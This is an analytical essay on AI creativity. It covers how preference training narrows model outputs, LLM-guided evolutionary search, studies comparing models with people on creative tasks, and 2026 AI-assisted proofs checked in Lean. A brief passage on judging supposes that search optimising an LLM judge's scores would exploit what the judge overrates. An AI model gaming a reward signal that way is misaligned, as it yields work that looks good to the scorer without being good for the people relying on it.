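After this broad training, the model goes through reinforcement learning, often with rewards from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Training on these rewards can narrow the first model's output even if the raters have excellent taste.

Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a story in any of three ways, and raters give these openings average scores of 8, 7 and 7. All three are good. But training that only maximises the average reward would make the model use the first opening every time, since any use of the others lowers the average. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, the best possible result is

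new probability of *i* ∝ (old probability of *i*) × exp(*r*_i / *β*)

where *r*_i is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". This formula has the same shape as the softmax, with *β* playing the part of the temperature. If *β* is 0.5, the first opening rises from 33 per cent to 79 per cent, and the others fall to less than 11 per cent each. A slight preference has become a strong habit.

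Averaging also penalises work that divides its readers. An opening that half the raters score 10 and half score 2 averages 6, so it loses to one that everybody scores 7. This gives Deresiewicz a stronger argument than the one about improbable words. He says that every great breakthrough in art is rejected by the standards of its day, and his examples include Cubism and bebop. He exaggerates, since Dickens was popular almost from the start, but a model trained on average ratings in 1907 would probably not have learned to paint like Picasso.

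*Assistance not Usurpation* argues that training on preferences pushes language models towards conventional outputs, and that together with next-token prediction it creates an "insurmountable novelty ceiling". The narrowing is plausible, and Neuroscience News reports a study that found the models' ideas remarkably alike. "Insurmountable" is harder to justify, because the narrowing comes from what developers chose to reward and how strongly they trained on it. They could reward answers that differ from the model's other answers, or train on particular readers' ratings instead of the average. They would then have to decide which differences are worth rewarding, and rewarding difference can produce a lot of bad stories.

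### Evolution with a language model

Some researchers have tried to combine a language model's knowledge with evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2024, and AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, are the best-known examples. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains how AlphaEvolve works:

1. The system keeps a population of candidate programs.
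2. A language model proposes changes to them.
3. A scoring function runs and grades each new program.
4. The best programs go back into the population, and the cycle repeats.

The language model doesn't change during the search. Another system, TTT-Discover, keeps training its model on the problem it is trying to solve.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers* applied a method like AlphaEvolve's to a puzzle about grids of zeros and ones. In its simplest form, the puzzle is to fit as many ones as possible into a grid without any four of them forming the corners of a rectangle. The answer for a three-by-three grid is six. The number of possible arrangements grows enormously for larger grids, but a computer can still check any proposed arrangement exactly.

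This design avoids some of the earlier objections. A program that the model would write only once in ten thousand attempts can survive if it scores well, so the result need not be typical of the model's output. The score also measures effectiveness directly, so Cropley's equation of effectiveness with probability no longer applies. The model's knowledge should also help. In the maze experiment, changes to the networks were random, whereas a language model can propose a change because a similar one worked in another field.

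The score is still a fixed target, and it can mislead a search just as the straight-line distance did. One defence is to keep a varied population. MAP-Elites, a method that *TurboEvolve* (2026) cites, does this by keeping the best candidate of each kind, even if it scores worse than candidates of other kinds. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote *Evolution through Large Models* (2023), which combines evolution with language models.

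AlphaEvolve has had many successors. OpenEvolve is an open-source version. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX. EvoX evolves its search method as well as the programs. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) cites CORAL and SwarmResearch, which coordinate several AI agents for open-ended discovery.

It is unclear how much of these systems' success comes from evolution, because a language model that makes thousands of separate attempts will sometimes find a good program too. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computing and compare their best results, much as Lehman and Stanley used random selection as a check on novelty search. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) calls for researchers to rethink how they evaluate these searches, and *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) proposes comparing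 them by the number of tokens they use. Which part of the system is responsible matters less for the question of whether machines can produce something new.

Budd and Scarfe accept that outside constraints make AI more creative within a particular field, but argue that the understanding in those constraints comes from people. This is true of the scoring function, which someone has to write. But being able to write a program that checks grids doesn't mean knowing which grid is best, and the search may find one that no specialist has seen.

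The need for a scoring function is a more practical limit, since judgement tasks such as writing a novel don't have one. A language model could act as the judge instead. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that such a judge's ratings of novelty agreed with expert writers' preferences better than a count of unusual word sequences did. This is a weak test, since most unusual word sequences didn't impress the experts. A search that optimised for the judge's ratings would also tend to find whatever the judge overrates.

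## How do language models compare with people on creative tasks?

If optimisation makes a language model's work bland or repetitive, comparing models with people on the same creative tasks should show it. Researchers have run many such comparisons, but the results depend on whether they look at single outputs or at collections. One story by a model might be as good as the average person's, even if a hundred of its stories share a plot. The results also become outdated quickly. The studies below all tested models older than the flagships that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November 2026 (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

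### Lists of words and uses

Psychologists often test divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the alternative uses task, people have a limited time to list uses for a common object, such as a brick. Scorers count the uses and judge how varied and unusual they are. Counting works badly for language models because they will list as many uses as the prompt demands. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) leaves the count out of its own creativity test for this reason. The task also doesn't require anyone to try the uses, so a use that sounds clever but wouldn't work can still earn points.

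The divergent association task is simpler. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. The program turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and related words get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for words with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated words. Each pair of words scores

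100 × (1 − cosine similarity)

and the final score is the average over all 21 pairs. If "cat" and "dog" had a similarity of 0.7, for example, that pair would score 30, while "cat" and "algebra", with a similarity of 0.1, would score 90.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96 per cent of people on this test, and that the older GPT-3.5 beat the average person. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both outscored people in a later comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues.

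Nakajima and colleagues then tried a program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary. None of the language models they tested scored higher than this program, at any temperature. Picking random nouns isn't creative, so a high score doesn't show that a model is creative. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) ranked 14 models against people on the same test. But if random nouns can score as high as the models, a rise or fall in a model's score is weak evidence about its creativity.

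The test may still be informative about people, since they don't normally choose words at random, and those who score high on it tend to score high on other creativity tests. But a correlation among people need not hold for machines.

Nakajima and colleagues tried to fix the test by requiring all ten words to relate to a cue. Given the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a list that included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "harmony". Random nouns score poorly on this version because they are unrelated to the cue. Smaller models generally scored highest for creativity, while more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied. The researchers suspect that the later stages of training cause this, but they did not test it.

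The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) gave a word-association test to models from the top 20 of a public leaderboard. The models did about as well as ordinary people, but the best person scored 0.85 and the best model 0.83. That gap is small, and a group's highest score also depends on how many take the test. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) notes that some earlier studies favoured people and others favoured models, probably because their methods differed. It therefore compares models separately with highly creative and less creative people. This seems sensible, because a model that matches the average person on a word test may still fall far short of a good novelist.

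### Stories and the judges who rate them

The standard way to judge stories and practical ideas is to have several trained people rate each one independently and average their ratings. This is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge, and two studies from 2026 tested how well that works.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 short stories that people had written for the Reddit forum WritingPrompts with 100 by five language models that were then state of the art. Readers rated the stories on eleven qualities without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. For creativity, the models' stories averaged 3.27 and the people's 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models did significantly better on only two qualities, level of detail and authenticity.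 With eleven comparisons, one such result by chance would not be surprising.

A language model's ratings of the same stories strongly favoured the ones by AI, all of which got full marks for creativity, originality and value. On the human stories, its ratings for surprise had almost no relation to the readers' (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement). Formulas did no better. For example, the Creativity Index, which penalises text that resembles existing writing, had a correlation of 0.07 with the readers' ratings for creativity.

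Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, found better agreement between models and people on short practical ideas. They collected 1,103 ideas about workplace problems and saving water from 293 people. Three trained human raters and six models (GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) rated every idea. The models' average ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.50, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in the human ratings (0.50² = 0.25). Because people wrote all the ideas, this result doesn't show whether the models would have favoured ideas by AI.

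In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues described 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with or without information such as brand and fashionability. The extra information changed how creative people thought the products were, but it barely affected the models' ratings. When models and people disagree, the models might sometimes be better judges of the idea because their ratings depend less on the brand.

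A model's narrow win is therefore hard to interpret when another model did the scoring. Dinu and colleagues asked 24 students and 24 models, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, to invent words and metaphors, such as "fur missiles" for small angry dogs. The models averaged 0.52 and the students 0.48, but the scoring tool relied on GPT-4 and the students were writing in a second language. In Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*, an academic describes line-editing a paper Claude Fable 5 had written to make it more readable. Fable and several other models all preferred the unedited version. This is one person's experience, but it fits the bias Tutone and colleagues found.

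### A test with advertisements

In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that language models pull creative work towards the average. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to shorten each of 1,045 advertising ideas by about 35, 70 and 95 per cent. The ideas came from the database of 55mv, the company whose research lab led the study. Metaphors and jokes disappeared first. An advertisement in which "tree people" represented hidden hazards became the statement that car sensors detect what the driver can't see.

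The researchers then asked the models to expand the shortest versions back into full advertisements. The new advertisements were longer and used varied words, but the researchers judged that they lacked the depth and distinctiveness of the originals. A few hints from the original, such as its metaphor or slogan, improved the results, though the models still used familiar devices.

The shortening stage is weak evidence about models in particular, because anyone who has to cut 95 per cent of an advertisement will probably keep the product and drop the joke. The natural comparison would be human copywriters doing the same exercise. The expansion stage is more interesting, but two of its four automatic scores measure how closely the new text resembles the original, so a brilliant advertisement with a different joke would score badly on both.

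The comparison with Galton doesn't quite work either. In the 19th century, Francis Galton noticed that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall but closer to the average. People did not all become the same height, because other children grow taller than their parents. Regression to the mean can therefore occur in a population that stays just as varied, so it can't by itself explain why a model's outputs would become alike.

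### Many answers to the same request

If a thousand companies each asked a chatbot for a slogan, each might be happy with its own until it saw how similar the others were. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this homogenisation in more than 70 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests, based on what real users had asked, 50 times each. They then measured how similar the answers were using embeddings of whole texts.

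When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies, used several identical phrases in describing a range of phone cases.

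A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much closer than that. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time. When they reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, pairs that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

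The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers from 25 models formed two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, with many rarer ideas making up the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly conclude that "two groups" is the wrong description, but the high share of rivers does little to ease concerns about sameness.

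They also point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of people might do the same. They tried to check this with answers from online workers, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, provide a human comparison for metaphors, although the work has not yet been through peer review. Native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors in one of three ways: without AI, with AI supplying the ideas, or with AI polishing their explanations of their own ideas. The researchers also had three models imitate the participants, using descriptions of each person's age, education, first language and so on. For each metaphor, they measured its similarity to the average of the others on the same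 topic. Lower numbers mean a more varied collection:

| Who produced the metaphors | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Non-native speakers, no AI | 0.40 |
| Native speakers, no AI | 0.42 |
| Non-native speakers, AI polishing | 0.41 |
| Native speakers, AI polishing | 0.43 |
| Non-native speakers, AI ideas | 0.45 |
| Native speakers, AI ideas | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitating all the writers | 0.56 |
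| Qwen3.5-27B imitating all the writers | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini imitating all the writers | 0.70 |

AI made the collection less varied when it supplied the ideas, but not noticeably when people came up with their own. The collection from the models imitating people was even less varied. If some participants in the group without AI secretly used a chatbot, the true gap between people and models is probably larger than the table shows.

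The comparison is between many people and one model at a time, which puts the model at a disadvantage. The model also writes each metaphor without access to its earlier ones, whereas a person writing several hundred about the same topic would know which ones to avoid. However, the similarities between different companies' models suggest that mixing several models would help less than one might hope.

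Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing whether AI had helped. AI ideas generally raised individual writers' ratings, so each writer has a reason to use the chatbot, even though the metaphors become less varied as a group. That loss of variety might not matter to a company that wants one decent slogan, but it would matter to a magazine editor choosing among a thousand submissions.

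### Can prompting or training restore variety?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether prompting could make models' metaphors more varied, using five rewordings of their request on twelve topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and do something else. All five usually raised the measured variety. With the best one, the share of answers using the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent, among answers with a single clear idea. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The models may have been expressing much the same ideas in more ways.

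Dong and Yakura also tried to get more varied writing from their three models. When the models wrote in the participants' native languages and translated the result, Claude's similarity fell to 0.53. Raising the temperature lowered similarity to about 0.50, where it levelled off. Only GPT-4o mini, at a temperature of 2, went below that, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish. Every readable collection was still less varied than the least varied human one.

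Changing the training might do more, since much of the narrowing seems to come from there. Jiang and colleagues favour this as part of the solution, because users would get variety without choosing special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies could add a better prompt that users don't see, and that nobody has shown in this debate that new training would work. In August 2026, Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* described a model from a new laboratory that treats sameness as a training problem. Its writing was less predictable, but "not necessarily any better." The available methods reduce sameness, but none of these tests shows that they remove it while keeping the quality.

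### Fiction and poetry

Literary writing is probably the hardest of these tasks for AI, because readers want originality and quality in the same piece and often disagree about both. In March 2025, the Guardian published "A Machine-Shaped Hand", a story of about 1,200 words that ChatGPT wrote about AI and grief. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first AI writing that had really struck him, according to RealClearBooks' *Literature Is Not a Vibe* (2025). By October he was more modest, and guessed that even GPT-7, which did not yet exist, might produce only the equivalent of "a real poet's okay poem".

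The journalist Jasmine Sun quotes that remark in a summary of her March 2026 essay for The Atlantic, for which she interviewed researchers, engineers, authors and people who label training data. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, Sun (2026) gives three reasons why models write badly: good writing is hard to evaluate, companies have other priorities, and writing well requires life experience. She thinks the first is probably the easiest to overcome.

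Her evidence is a 2023 study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty. He asked literary agents, professors and students on master's programmes in writing what makes a good short story of the kind The New Yorker publishes, and turned their answers into 14 questions. One was whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate. Experts who used these questions in a blind test largely agreed with one another, even on qualities such as originality. They also consistently rated the stories by language models below those by people.

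This seems to conflict with the result from Tutone and colleagues, whose readers found little difference between people's stories and AI's. Likely reasons include the newer models in the later study and its human stories, which came from an internet forum rather than a leading magazine. Together the results suggest that AI can match amateur fiction, but they don't show how far the best recent models are from professional writers.

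People who work with language models still complain about their prose. *Why AI writing is mid*, an Interconnects post by someone who has spent years training language models, reports that large ones such as GPT-5 Pro sometimes produce a great sentence but rarely several in a row. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 Pro, so this complaint may be out of date. To test whether it still holds, human experts would need to compare writing by the November 2026 models with writing by published authors, without knowing which is which.

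### A limit of the method or a choice by companies?

One explanation for dull AI prose is that AI companies don't want anything else. Most of their customers need clear emails and reports, where artistic risks would be unwelcome. Sun found that companies put little effort into judging good writing. One writing evaluator at the data company Scale AI had to assess tone by counting exclamation marks and grade fan fiction on its factual accuracy. A model trained on rewards like these would be unlikely to write good fiction, whatever the training method.

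The essay *mode collapse* suggests that the later training that turns language models into chatbots may suppress an ability to write creatively. AI Central's *Creativity Demands Specialization* makes the stronger claim that a model fresh from its basic training on text "writes fiction with real range" and that each round of safety training reduces that range, but it cites no measurements. Nakajima and colleagues found that smaller models gave more varied words than advanced ones. This is consistent with the idea, but there are other possible explanations because the models differed in many ways besides their safety training.

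If companies' priorities alone explained how well language models write fiction, a firm that sells only to novelists should do much better. One such firm, Sudowrite, trained a model called Muse on fiction and added a setting for how adventurous its prose should be. AI Central reports that reviewers praise Muse, but doesn't name them. Sudowrite is also small and can't spend what OpenAI or Google can, so even a poor result from Muse would not show that the method has reached its limit.

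The other explanation is that better rewards would not be enough. Sun's third reason, that writing needs a life to draw on, is a version of the argument in *Infinite midwit* that a model has read the cookbook but never tasted the meal. It is trained on thousands of descriptions of grief, but has never observed anything about grief that nobody wrote down. This could limit its best work even if its average work became excellent. Existing tests can't distinguish this limit from poor training, because both would produce the same flat stories.

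Product choices probably explain much of the sameness, since changes in wording alone can reduce it. It is less certain that they explain the lack of great writing. Economist Tyler Cowen and businessman Patrick Collison, who are enthusiastic about technology and fund new work in aesthetics, wrote that they "haven't seen much great work that only uses AI." A large company could test the product explanation by training one of its best models on the judgements of experts like Chakrabarty's and leaving out the training that makes it a polite assistant. If the result still lost badly to good human writers in a blind test, the case that the method itself is limited would be much stronger.

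## Has AI produced original mathematics and science?

Mathematics is probably the clearest test of whether machines can produce something original, because a proof, unlike a story, is either correct or incorrect, and a computer can now check which. In 2026, AI systems helped to settle several famous problems. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

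The best-known results come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a large financial interest in impressing people. Peter Woit, in *End of Civilization News*, argues that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on how investors compare the two companies' technology, and that this largely explains why they put such resources into obscure conjectures. This financial motive is a good reason to ask who checked each result, though it doesn't make a proof wrong. It is also a reason to be even more careful with a company's claims about how much of the work its model did, since no proof checker can test them.

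### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians normally check a new proof by reading it. For an important result this takes months, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, and mistakes can survive for years, as Kempe's did in the four-colour problem. A proof assistant is software that checks proofs. Hindustan Times explains that one of them, Lean, began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a way to verify that other software works as intended. A user writes every definition and step of an argument in Lean's programming language. A small part of Lean called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier results.

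The code must include steps a human reader would find obvious, so it is usually much longer than an ordinary proof. The ratio of the two lengths is called the "de Bruijn factor" (Computational Complexity, a theoretical computer science blog, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao needed a team of volunteers to put one of his own proofs into Lean. Language models can now write this code. A model may produce thousands of flawed arguments along the way, but the kernel rejects them, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model.

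noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three limits of the kernel's check. First, a proof can use an added axiom that assumes the difficult part. Second, it can contain a gap, which Lean allows with the placeholder "sorry", or rely on less trusted software for part of the checking. Third, the theorem in the file might not be the one announced. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but mistakenly defines "prime" to mean "odd". Lean will accept an easy proof of a statement that isn't about primes. A simple command lists the axioms a proof relies on, but a person has to read the statement to check that it matches the claim.

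### From May to October

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one centimetre apart. A straight row of points can give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. Some 80 years ago, Paul Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangement, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. The disproof shows that it can grow faster than he thought. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In a comment on Woit's post, Nick Patterson points out that the solution used deep mathematics associated with Golod and Shafarevich, whose best-known theorem is in algebra rather than plane geometry.

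In August, Anthropic reported a result about the zeta function, which is also the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The function starts from the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers, and Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of one half.

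The zeros determine how far the primes can deviate from their expected frequency. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard estimate is too high by about 130. If Riemann was right, the error in this estimate for the primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is a million.

Someone at Anthropic asked a research version of its model Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it produced a new result about the zeros, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Two of the company's own mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work, and a Lean version passed a standard validation tool. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result significant progress on a related problem but said the hypothesis was no closer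 to being solved.

OpenAI's next announcement, on 8 September, was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to model the flow of liquids and gases. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching an infinite speed. OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version of the problem in which an outside force pushes the fluid. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts.

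Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted their own results the same day, showing that several related fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster wrote that no language model had proposed their programme. He credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been studying forced breakdowns for several years. So people had found a promising approach before September, when AI may have done much of the work.

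On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the harder result, a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that their 79-page paper depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without one could contain errors. OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that limits the error in counting primes using a power of *x* between one half and one. A 199-page paper, also written by AI, explained the argument. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan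 Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, that he had never expected to see this proved in his lifetime.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note on his website. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science (2026). The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study questions such as how many primes end in 1 or 3.

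Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* traces the approach to Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. Roughly, his method builds a function that equals zero many times over at each point he wants to count. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. Calculus shows whether a function has a repeated zero, but this test doesn't work for whole numbers.

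Alpöge writes that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simplified problem in which two ideas could be combined. He replaced the calculus with a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He credits Claude with proposing a chain of length √*X* to study the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand steps for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

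Steven Strogatz, a Cornell mathematician, concluded that Alpöge had played a central part by telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a report reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Strogatz's assessment seems fair on the evidence so far, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and announced the proof in the week that the company's shares began trading. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

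He also admits he isn't an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used. His description of those parts paraphrases a summary Claude wrote, and he warns that it "might make zero sense". Even an honest account of who had which idea could therefore be wrong if the person giving it doesn't fully understand the ideas.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. A day later, two organisations that support Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how members of the two communities had checked it:

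- They confirmed that the theorem in the file really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- They ran several independent checkers, written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.
- They ran the checks on an inert copy, so that nothing hidden in Alpöge's code could interfere.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a detailed log of the checks. According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the checks finished by 22 November had found no errors, though Lean's own kernel was still rechecking the complete exported proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors either. For the proof to be wrong, several separately written programs would have to miss the same mistake, or many specialists would have to misread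 a short statement of a famous problem. Neither is impossible, but this proof has been checked more thoroughly than most published proofs.

Alpöge caused some confusion by mentioning a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said this was a joke. He also conceded that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument took up 6.6 per cent of it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest built the tools for that argument, and much of it was established mathematics not yet in Lean's library. Removing unused code would have saved only about 8 per cent.

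On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000. Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across what had been separate files, and then packed it up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people mainly gave directions and suggestions. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein checked the compact version the next day and again found no errors.

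Five days' work removed more than 99 per cent of the proof, which suggests that a proof's length is a poor guide to how complicated the argument has to be. The original proof had looked like brute force, a common picture of machine mathematics in which a computer succeeds by working through more steps than any person could.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Mathematicians cannot simply read and learn from even the 76,000-line version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, told Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof "doesn't answer" at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it.

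Others were more impressed. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said the work could rank among the pinnacles of mathematics once people understand it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Yates expects people to remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

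In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further than Radziwiłł. They argue that the AI results aren't proofs, because a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. This resembles Kelly's argument that proving something means proving it *to* someone. There is a good case for their view of what mathematicians want. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, also describes human understanding as the goal of mathematical research.

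But refusing to call it a "proof" would change little about what the machine did. Mathematicians have published hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the "if". The objection may also weaken soon, because people are already working out the explanation. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an account by Rubinstein that sets out the central argument in 15 steps. The proof constructs mathematical objects so highly divisible that they conflict with a limit on their size. In a simple case, a whole number between 0 and a million that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) can only be 0.

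A fuller explanation was still unfinished in early December. Rubinstein's longer exposition, written with help from Claude and two other AI tools, ran to 265 pages and lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other expositions, which also relied heavily on AI, were each over 1,000 pages, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not prove one of the bounds it needs.

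The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. It normally requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

### Proofs, connections and concepts

Mathematicians can be creative by finding a proof, by connecting fields that seemed unrelated, or by inventing a concept or question that others go on to use. The 2026 results are strong evidence that AI can be creative in finding proofs. Specialists had tried for decades to settle these problems, so the AI probably didn't copy the solutions. In Boden's terms, the results show at least exploratory creativity.

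There is also good evidence that AI can connect fields. The Erdős result apparently came from applying algebra to a problem about points on a plane. According to Rubinstein, the Riemann proof connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. It's harder to say how much of the connecting Claude did, because Alpöge had set out to combine two ideas.

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis may be a clearer case. Keating said it uses many things that people had "toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. If recombining familiar ideas can solve problems that Keating never expected to see solved, a critic who takes his comment as confirmation that language models only recombine understates what recombination can do.

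It is less clear whether any of the proofs contains a new concept. In March, Tao said mathematicians were "pretty sure" that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between seemingly unrelated areas. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes only the first half of this remark and argues that Claude doesn't seem to have invented new kinds of mathematics. That may be right, but according to Tao's full remark, a new connection would have been enough.

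Keating's first impression was that the Riemann proof uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's, while Maynard thought it too early to separate deep conceptual advances from existing techniques. Most of the code builds tools, many of them well established, which slightly suggests that the proof relies on existing techniques. But 6.6 per cent of 17 million lines is still more than a million lines, which could easily contain a new idea.

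One way to tell whether the proof contains a new concept is to see whether mathematicians use part of it elsewhere, as they did with the concepts of Noether and Grothendieck. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. Its Lean proof assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and as of 30 November someone still had to confirm that these matched the published theorems. If the extension is correct, the method is reusable, but that would not show that it contains a new concept.

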